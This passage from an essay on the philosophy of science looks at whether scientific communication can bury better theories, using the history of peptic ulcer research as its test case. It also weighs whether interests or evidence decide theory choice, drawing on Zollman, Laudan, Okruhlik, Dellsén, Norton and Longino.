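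They also point out that sharing less is an odd remedy when data are already scarce. Researchers could instead agree on how much evidence they need before dropping a theory, or some could keep testing the less promising option. In a related model, researchers sometimes deliberately try the option that looks worse. The ring does better than the complete network when they do this 5% of the time, but worse when they do it 35% of the time.

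This strongly challenges any general advice that scientists should communicate less. It also suggests that some of these mistakes do little harm, because a doctor who wrongly prefers A to a method that works 50.1% of the time loses one success in a thousand patients. But a small difference in results can matter more when the aim is to find the true theory, as it did with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity.

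### Sharing conclusions instead of data

Other models suggest that the effect of communication depends on what people share. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes a game in which people guess whether a bag holds more red or more blue marbles. Each person in turn draws three marbles privately, then announces a guess. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said red.

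The first person must have drawn at least two reds. Combined with your own draw, that makes the evidence either even or in favour of red, and the other two announcements tip it slightly further towards red. So you say red, and so does everyone after you. The group never learns what the later players drew, so it can be wrong even if most of the marbles they drew were blue. Groups in laboratory experiments largely behaved this way. In this game, the players would do better if they shared more information by showing each other their marbles.

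Sharing opinions can also help researchers choose the better theory. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated a community choosing between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of burning. Eight researchers saw only how much gas a burning substance took up, which both theories predicted equally well. Another eight saw its change in mass, which only the oxygen theory predicted correctly. When the researchers exchanged only their beliefs about what each theory predicted, the first group came to favour phlogiston. When they also told each other how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen.

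Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated researchers who copy parts of whichever theories look most successful. In their 2,301 simulations, researchers could judge a theory only by data they had already collected, while the program also measured how well the theory described the simulated world. Communities that copied apparent success were good at discarding poor theories, but they explored fewer possibilities and missed better ones. Their theories looked better than they were, especially when the problem was complex. Copying what looks best is reasonable for an individual, so this is another way a sensible community can neglect a good theory.

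Experiments with people give mixed results. Rosenstock and colleagues cite one in which less connected groups seemed to do better at difficult searches. But Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that groups scored higher when information could pass between members in fewer steps. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reanalysed Mason and Watts's 232 games and got a p-value of 0.010. Treating the eight networks, rather than the games, as the independent observations raises it to 0.082, which makes the result less secure. Zollman now concludes that there is no simple relationship between how connected people are and how accurate their beliefs become.

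### Did one study bury the bacterial theory of ulcers?

The standard historical example of Zollman's effect is the peptic ulcer, a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In the nineteenth century some doctors blamed bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Doctors concentrated on reducing acid until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* is the main cause of ulcers.

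Zollman wrote in 2010 that "Palmer's study was too influential". On his reading, each doctor was right to take a large and careful study seriously, but research on the better hypothesis stopped because almost everyone did so. If fewer people had read the study, or more had been stubborn, somebody might have found the bacterium sooner. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, note that many histories also treat 1954 as the turning point, and say that researchers had investigated both hypotheses until then.

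Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether this was true. They collected English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Of the 162 relevant papers they could obtain, only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed it in any detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for that decade and the next.

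| Search | Papers, 1943–1953 | Papers, 1954–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Peptic ulcer and bacteria | 10 | 13 |
| Peptic ulcer and acid | 71 | 136 |
| Peptic ulcer and vagotomy (cutting a nerve that controls acid) | 234 | 205 |
| Peptic ulcer, all papers | 2,579 | 3,251 |

Papers that mentioned bacteria made up about 0.4% of the total both before and after Palmer's study, and most of the ten published before it were not about bacteria as a cause. If Palmer had ended an active line of research, the share would probably have fallen.

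Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons why doctors had already lost interest. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria. Edward Rosenow thought streptococci spread to the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, but others could not reproduce his results. Vagotomy, introduced for ulcers in 1943, appeared to work. Many doctors also came to blame stress, especially when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. By the 1940s, many thought ulcers had several causes, so they were not simply choosing between acid and bacteria.

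This history also helps explain why nobody corrected Palmer. In 1940, two researchers recommended a silver stain for finding the bacteria. Palmer cited their paper, but few people still had a reason to follow it up.

The correction covers only English-language journals, and there are too few citation records from the period to show how many people relied on Palmer. His study could still have discouraged a revival, or made doctors slower to believe Warren and Marshall. But the correction is good evidence that the bacterial hypothesis had very few active supporters for Palmer to discourage.

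The two-option problem may still explain part of the neglect. Rosenow's failure counted against his particular bacteria and his account of how they reached the stomach, but not against every bacterial cause. Treatments aimed at acid gave results doctors could see. If doctors stopped looking for bacteria for these reasons, they also stopped collecting the evidence that could have changed their minds. This would explain the neglect without supposing they communicated too much.

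Even so, the neglect of the bacterial hypothesis would not be reasonable. Šešelja and Straßer argue that it was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, because its supporters had good replies available to each of the main objections. The silver stain already existed, so a better test would not have needed a new technique.

### A mechanism in search of an example

Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example of scientists abandoning the better theory mainly because misleading results spread too widely. They think misleading results more often start a controversy, because wide publicity also brings more critics. Scientists were slow to accept Mendel's genetics and Wegener's theory of continental drift, but Radomski and colleagues do not think the spread of misleading results was the main reason for either delay.

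A lack of examples doesn't refute the model. The doctor's calculation proves that someone can abandon the better option without bias, stigma or a shortage of money. Rosenstock and colleagues say that Zollman's simulations similarly describe something that could happen in real science, which is a reason to look for it. But the simulations can't show how often it happens, or whether scientists should share less. To work that out, we would need to know how similar the rival theories' results are, how much data arrives at a time and how many people are working on each theory.

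It also matters whether scientists who give up on a theory stop producing evidence about it, as they do in the model. Astronomers who believe Newton's law still collect measurements that others can use to test MOND. By contrast, most laboratories that gave up on cold fusion produced no more evidence about it.

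## Does it follow that interests, and not evidence, decide what science accepts?

The doctor who gave up the better treatment after ten unlucky trials had no prejudice against it and nothing to gain by dropping it. Some philosophers and sociologists make the much stronger claim that evidence never settles which theory to accept, and that scientists' social interests settle it instead, including their careers, politics, loyalties and wish for influence.

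### From underdetermination to interests

The argument has four steps:

1. Logic and evidence never single out one theory.
2. Scientists nevertheless agree on one.
3. Something other than logic and evidence must therefore produce the agreement.
4. That something is their social interests.

Norton calls this the "gap argument". The British philosopher Mary Hesse made a version of it in 1980. She thought Quine had shown that scientists need criteria beyond logic and data to choose a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she considered it "only a short step" from this to explaining those criteria by social factors, since different groups use different criteria.

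The sociologist David Bloor started from the historical observation that scientists sometimes change their beliefs without new evidence, and sometimes keep them despite much awkward evidence. Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* quotes his conclusion that the stability of a system of belief is "the prerogative of its users". Another sociologist, Harry Collins, said that the natural world has a "small or nonexistent role" in making scientific knowledge.

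### What is possible and what is reasonable

In his 1990 reply, Laudan's main complaint is that the argument depends on confusing what scientists could believe without contradicting themselves with what they could reasonably believe. He distinguishes four relations between a theory and the evidence, and the case of Uranus can illustrate them.

| Relation | What astronomers could have done to save Newton's mechanics |
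|---|---|
| The theory is compatible with the evidence | Drop the assumption that there are seven planets and put nothing in its place. The mechanics no longer conflicts with the observations, but it no longer predicts any planet's position either |
| The theory entails the evidence | Assume that an unknown influence moves Uranus exactly as observed. The observations now follow, but only because astronomers have written them in |
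| The theory explains the evidence | Suppose that an eighth planet is pulling on Uranus |
| The evidence supports the theory | Calculate where that planet must be, look there and find Neptune |

Anyone can make a theory compatible with the evidence by deleting assumptions. According to Laudan, nobody has proved that scientists can always find sensible new assumptions from which the conflicting observation would follow. Even if they could, the repaired theory might still have much less support than its rival.

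Laudan also separates the claim that every theory has some equally well-supported rival from the claim that all rivals are equally well supported. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these emeralds refute "all emeralds are red". Similarly, the grocery bill left four possible baskets but ruled out six oranges. Interests might decide between tied theories, but this would not make it reasonable to accept a theory that the evidence counts heavily against.

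One theory can also be better supported than another when both predict the same result. Suppose two theories have prior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.03, and both predict with certainty a result that had an overall probability of 0.5. Bayes' theorem raises them to 0.6 and 0.06, so one is still ten times as probable as the other. Bloor could reasonably ask whether interests influenced the priors. But the priors matter less once scientists test predictions on which the theories differ. If two independent results are each ten times as likely on the less probable theory, its odds relative to the other theory go from 1:10 to 10:1.

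Laudan also objects that underdetermination concerns logical relations between statements, so it implies nothing about what causes a scientist to believe them. He thinks Hesse overlooked ordinary inductive reasoning by treating everything beyond deductive logic as social. He compares Bloor's argument to saying that surgery is never the right treatment for gallstones because it is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes fails.

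### The shape of the Earth

Laudan uses a dispute about the shape of the Earth to show that rules and evidence can decide between two theories. Newton's theory implied that the Earth's rotation makes it bulge at the equator. Followers of Descartes expected the Earth to be a sphere or to be stretched towards the poles. If the Earth bulges at the equator, its surface curves less near the poles, so surveyors must travel farther there to change their latitude by one degree. By modern measurements, a degree of latitude is about 111.7 km long near the poles and 110.6 km near the equator.

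In the 1730s the Paris Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Lapland and Peru to make this comparison, and the results favoured Newton. In Laudan's account, both sides relied on the rule that if a test presupposes neither theory, scientists should accept the one that predicted the result correctly. He doesn't claim that the measurements proved Newton's theory or excluded every other rival.

Laudan's further claim that the people who collected the data mostly sympathised with Newton's opponents is too simple, because Pierre-Louis Maupertuis, who led the Lapland expedition, had already defended Newton in print. The Cassini family provides better evidence that measurements can overcome an interest. Jacques Cassini had argued from French surveys that the Earth was stretched from pole to pole, and he disputed Maupertuis's result. His son repeated the French survey around 1740, and the new measurements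 also supported an Earth that bulges at the equator.

### Can scientists change the rules?

A follower of Quine can answer Laudan that the rules of good reasoning are themselves beliefs, so people can revise them too. A committed Cartesian could reject the rule about predictions instead of Descartes's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each revision may then look reasonable by the rules it adopts, leaving no neutral way to compare them. Sociologists such as Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer add that scientific rules last only as long as scientists keep agreeing on them.

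This answer shows that no argument could force someone to accept Newton if they were willing to give up enough rules, but not that people in real disputes do this. The Cassinis had used surveys to support their own view, so they could hardly reject surveys when the results went against them. Anyone who gives up a rule to save one theory also loses any other beliefs that depended on that rule.

In *Underdetermination undeterred*, Potter defends the feminist scholars who use underdetermination in case studies, arguing that Laudan and Leplin's attack fails. Those studies aim to show that factors other than evidence sometimes influence what scientists accept. A single good case could establish that, whereas Bloor's conclusion is about all of science.

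### Other ways to fill the gap

Even if evidence leaves a choice open, it doesn't follow that social interests settle it. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, accepts underdetermination but thinks scientists often choose between theories that the evidence supports equally by appealing to "cognitive values" such as simplicity. His example comes from Greek astronomy.

Greek astronomers believed that the Sun moves uniformly in circles, but winter in the northern hemisphere was about six days shorter than summer, which suggested that the Sun speeds up. They had two ways to explain this:

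- The Sun moves uniformly around a circle of radius *R*, but the Earth is a distance *e* from its centre.
- The Earth is at the centre of a circle of radius *R*. The Sun is on a small circle of radius *e*, whose own centre moves around the large one.

Suppose the line from the centre of the small circle to the Sun always points in the same direction. In both models, the Sun's position relative to the Earth is then the sum of two arrows, one of length *R* that turns once a year and one of length *e* that does not turn. The models therefore always put the Sun in the same place, as Apollonius of Perge proved in about 200 BC. Ptolemy later chose the off-centre circle because it needed one motion instead of two.

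A taste for simplicity may have social causes too, as Bloor could say, but he would need evidence about Greek astronomers to show it, because the fact that two theories fit the observations equally well doesn't show why people chose one of them. A choice could also depend on psychological habit, chance, a shortage of money or, as in Cushing's alternative history of quantum mechanics, the order in which people propose the theories.

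The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers who take underdetermination seriously are still not persuaded by the case studies meant to show that interests settle the choice between theories. Norton recommends investigating each case directly. The renewed funding for cold fusion after a negative result is fairly good evidence that reputation affects what scientists pursue, but much weaker evidence that it affects what they accept, because most physicists still don't accept cold fusion.

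### The best of a slanted set

Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, makes a different argument that survives Laudan's reply. She supposes that scientists compare theories perfectly fairly, and argues that social assumptions can still affect the result:

1. Scientists can compare a theory only with rivals that somebody has stated and developed far enough to test.
2. Social assumptions influence which rivals people state and develop.
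3. If all the available rivals share an assumption, the winner of a fair comparison will share it too.
4. Fair comparison therefore cannot guarantee that scientists will get rid of the assumption.

Laudan accepts the first step, since he describes theory choice as a comparison of existing rivals. He also says scientists rarely face more than a handful of rivals and can usually find good reasons to prefer one. Okruhlik replies that this doesn't explain why they have those rivals and not others. Her argument resembles van Fraassen's bad-lot argument, but she adds a reason why the available theories might all be wrong in the same way.

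One of Okruhlik's examples is the theory that men's hunting drove human evolution. Anthropologists who believed it interpreted ancient stone tools as hunting equipment. Others later proposed that women had invented tools for gathering food, and had used sticks and reeds before anyone made stone tools. Gathering may have supplied up to 80% of the diet in hunter-gatherer societies. Okruhlik thinks the newer theory made people notice how much the standard interpretation depended on an assumption about men, though she doesn't claim that the newer theory is true.

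A missing rival hypothesis can also affect which experiments scientists run. In a study of rhesus monkeys, Carpenter removed the dominant males to test whether they kept order in the group. He did not remove other monkeys for comparison, so any disorder might have come from losing members of the group, whatever their rank. Someone with a theory in which females or younger males kept order would probably have wanted that comparison.

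In Okruhlik's example from nineteenth-century brain science, scientists who believed women were less intelligent first appealed to men's larger brains, but by that measure elephants should be cleverer than people. They then compared brain size with body size, and dropped that measure too because it favoured women. They had rival hypotheses available but refused to let any result count against their assumption. Laudan can call this bad reasoning, but the hunting theory is a different case because it could have won a fair comparison.

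The review *Biology and Society* (1998) accepts that Okruhlik's argument is partly right but reasonably objects that many of her examples involve extreme underdetermination. Wooden tools usually rot, so archaeologists have little evidence about who used them, while physicists can often make millions of measurements. Okruhlik herself sees no reason to expect the same kind or degree of gender bias in physics as in biology. But physicists can share other assumptions, and more data won't by itself produce a theory without them.

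### A new rival without new data

In *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing*, Dellsén points out that Okruhlik wrongly assumes scientists can say only that a theory is better than its rivals. They also say that theories are probably true. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, gave a probability of 90% to 100% that humans had contributed to changes in extreme temperatures. A defender of science could therefore say that scientists test each theory on its own merits, whatever rivals people have thought of.

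Dellsén repairs the argument by treating the discovery of a new rival theory as a kind of evidence. The discovery can show that there are more plausible theories than people realised, which should make them less confident in the old ones. In the decade after Einstein published special relativity in 1905, European physicists lost confidence in Lorentz's ether theory, although they gained almost no new experimental evidence about either theory.

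Suppose scientists give H1 a probability of 0.5, H2 0.3, and the catch-all, which covers theories nobody has stated, 0.2. Somebody then proposes a new theory, H3. The scientists find it plausible enough to give it 0.3, and they reduce the catch-all to 0.1. H1 and H2 must now share 0.6 instead of 0.8. If their ratio stays the same, H1 falls from 0.5 to 0.375 without any new experiment.

If people mostly look for rivals to theories they dislike, those theories will lose probability in this way while their favourites keep theirs. Dellsén's example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, a smoker who received a fee from the tobacco industry. Fisher proposed that the early stages of lung cancer might make people smoke, although most medical researchers thought smoking caused the cancer. Dellsén also cites Elisabeth Lloyd's review of 21 evolutionary explanations of the female orgasm, 20 of which assumed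 it was an adaptation. Lloyd attributed this partly to a habit of assuming female sexuality works like male sexuality.

Scientists who know about this problem can partly correct for it by giving the catch-all a higher probability when few people have looked for rivals. That would make them less confident in their favourite theory without giving them a better one.

### When does somebody supply the missing rival?

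Norton argues in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that the evidence in a mature science supports one theory best. He thinks competition between theories is unstable because a theory that gains a small lead establishes facts that support further conclusions, while its rival needs increasingly implausible repairs.

One of his examples is the contest between the big bang theory and the steady state theory, in which the universe has no beginning and new matter appears as it expands. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson announced that they had detected cosmic microwave radiation. Big bang cosmologists had predicted something like it, but Penzias and Wilson had measured only one wavelength, 7.4 cm. To confirm the prediction, astronomers had to show that the radiation had the spectrum of a body at a single temperature. NASA's COBE satellite showed this conclusively in 1989.

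Steady state theorists tried to explain the radiation too. One proposal was that space is slightly opaque, so it absorbs radiation and re-emits it. But space opaque enough to do this would have hidden distant radio sources that astronomers could see. Another proposal, that tiny iron whiskers absorbed starlight, also failed. The contest took about three decades to settle, and people worked seriously on both theories before the evidence eliminated the steady state theory.

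Norton's argument depends on scientists continuing to explore the evidence. If they neglect a theory, the process he describes can work against it unfairly. A theory with more researchers will produce more successful results, and the neglected one's unfinished parts can look like faults. Norton also accepts that people may not favour the best-supported theory, since they may not have thought of it, so he and Okruhlik can both be right.

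Scientists are more likely to look beyond a slanted set of theories when the whole set fails. Astronomers tried to explain Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, a slightly flattened Sun, a cloud of matter around the Sun and a small change to Newton's inverse-square law. None of these worked, so they had good reason to look for a different kind of theory. By contrast, the hunting theory could explain stone tools well enough that its supporters had no such reason to look elsewhere.

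Newcomers can help a field find rivals to theories that appear to work. According to Dellsén, anthropologists seriously challenged the hunting theory only after many women entered the field in the 1970s. But newcomers with the same training as everyone else may miss the same rivals, and those who do think of one may find nobody to fund its development.

### Who should supply the critics?

The American philosopher Helen Longino argues that evidence supports a theory only in combination with background assumptions. People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, however careful they are. She therefore treats objectivity as an achievement of communities, which need members with different values to expose one another's assumptions. In her 1990 book *Science as Social Knowledge*, she sets four conditions for such a community:

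- It has recognised places to publish and discuss criticism.
- Its members change their views in response to criticism.
- They share some standards that critics can appeal to.
- All qualified members have equal intellectual authority.

Peirce also thought that people could reach the truth only as a community, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*. Longino's conditions help us judge how far to trust agreement. The cold fusion researchers whom Goodstein described had few critics among themselves and little access to journals, so their agreement with one another was weak evidence that they were right.

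Critics with different values are most likely to help when the shared assumption involves values, as in anthropology. In physics, different training or opinions about what a good theory looks like may matter more. Critics also don't need pure motives. Fisher had reasons to want smoking to be harmless, but other researchers could still test his proposal. Most smokers who develop cancer started smoking decades earlier, which counts against his proposal regardless of who paid him.

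Kitcher is less worried about rivals nobody has produced. In his 1993 book *The Advancement of Science*, he says that anyone who thinks a rival explanation threatens a successful theory should state it, so that others can judge how serious it is. This is a sensible response to someone who wants scientists to give up a theory merely because a better one is possible, but it is less fair to someone who is asking for money to develop a rival and may not be able to produce it otherwise. Kitcher's own model gives communities a reason to support some people who work on less promising theories.

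### Could physics have turned out differently?

The philosopher Ian Hacking used "contingentism" for the view that a science could have developed into an equally successful form that is incompatible with the one we have. "Inevitabilism" denies this. Trizio (2015), in *Scientific Realism and the Contingency of the History of Science*, identifies Cushing's history of quantum mechanics and Andrew Pickering's work as the classic cases for contingentism. Pickering argued that particle physics could have succeeded without quarks.

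In *How many Sciences for One World?*, Trizio (2008) defends a qualified contingentism on the grounds that science requires creativity and that researchers can legitimately follow many paths to a good fit. For Trizio, an interesting alternative must be about the same things, come from people capable of doing research, and differ in more than its vocabulary.

Hacking thought that scientific realists, who believe successful theories are at least roughly true, tend to be inevitabilists. *Scientific Realism, Approximate Truth and Contingency in Science* notes that others have since questioned this connection. A realist can believe that general relativity is roughly true and also that physicists might never have found it.

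Norton points out that mature sciences are much the same across cultures. Lysenko's false biology depended on political support in the Soviet Union, and it failed when he lost that support. Norton takes this to show that such distortions don't last, but it also shows that politics can protect a bad theory for decades. Scientists around the world now read the same journals and learn from similar textbooks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate communities had arrived at the same physics independently.

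Physicists could plausibly have made discoveries in a different order, or never studied some questions. The claim that a different physics could have been equally successful is harder to support, since nobody has built one. Cushing's example comes closest, but it concerns only the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

### Three meanings of "evidence alone eliminates hypotheses"

Logic and evidence alone cannot decide which theory is correct. A failed prediction does not show whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption is wrong, which is Duhem's problem, and ruling out the known rivals does not rule out those nobody has listed. But if scientists have good independent evidence for the auxiliary assumptions, an observation can refute a theory or make it very improbable. This also applies to theories nobody has stated, if they make the same false prediction.

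Interests, and not evidence, explain why some theories lost their supporters, but not all. Measurements ended the case for a stretched Earth and for the steady state theory. But nobody built the repaired emission theory that Duhem thought possible, and doctors mostly stopped considering bacteria as a cause of ulcers, though the idea had not been well tested. A theory's disappearance alone therefore does not show that evidence eliminated it.

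The claim that evidence decides what science accepts is most defensible as a norm. Only evidence, and general standards for judging it such as consistency and simplicity, should count against the truth of a theory, not the fact that it is embarrassing, unpatentable or bad for someone's career. Scientists may still consider cost and usefulness when they choose what to pursue, and may demand more evidence before relying on a theory if a mistake would be very harmful. But they can claim that evidence has eliminated the alternatives only if someone has looked for those alternatives and tested them.

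The same norm prevents supporters of a neglected theory from treating its neglect as evidence for it. Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of being true, and scientists neglect half of all true theories of this kind and 80% of false ones. Learning that they have neglected this one should lower its probability to about 6%. If they neglected true and false theories equally often, the probability should stay at 10%. Neglect would raise the probability only if scientists were more likely to neglect true theories than false ones. That could happen if, for example, a company was hiding a result it already knew, but the theory's supporters would need separate evidence of this.
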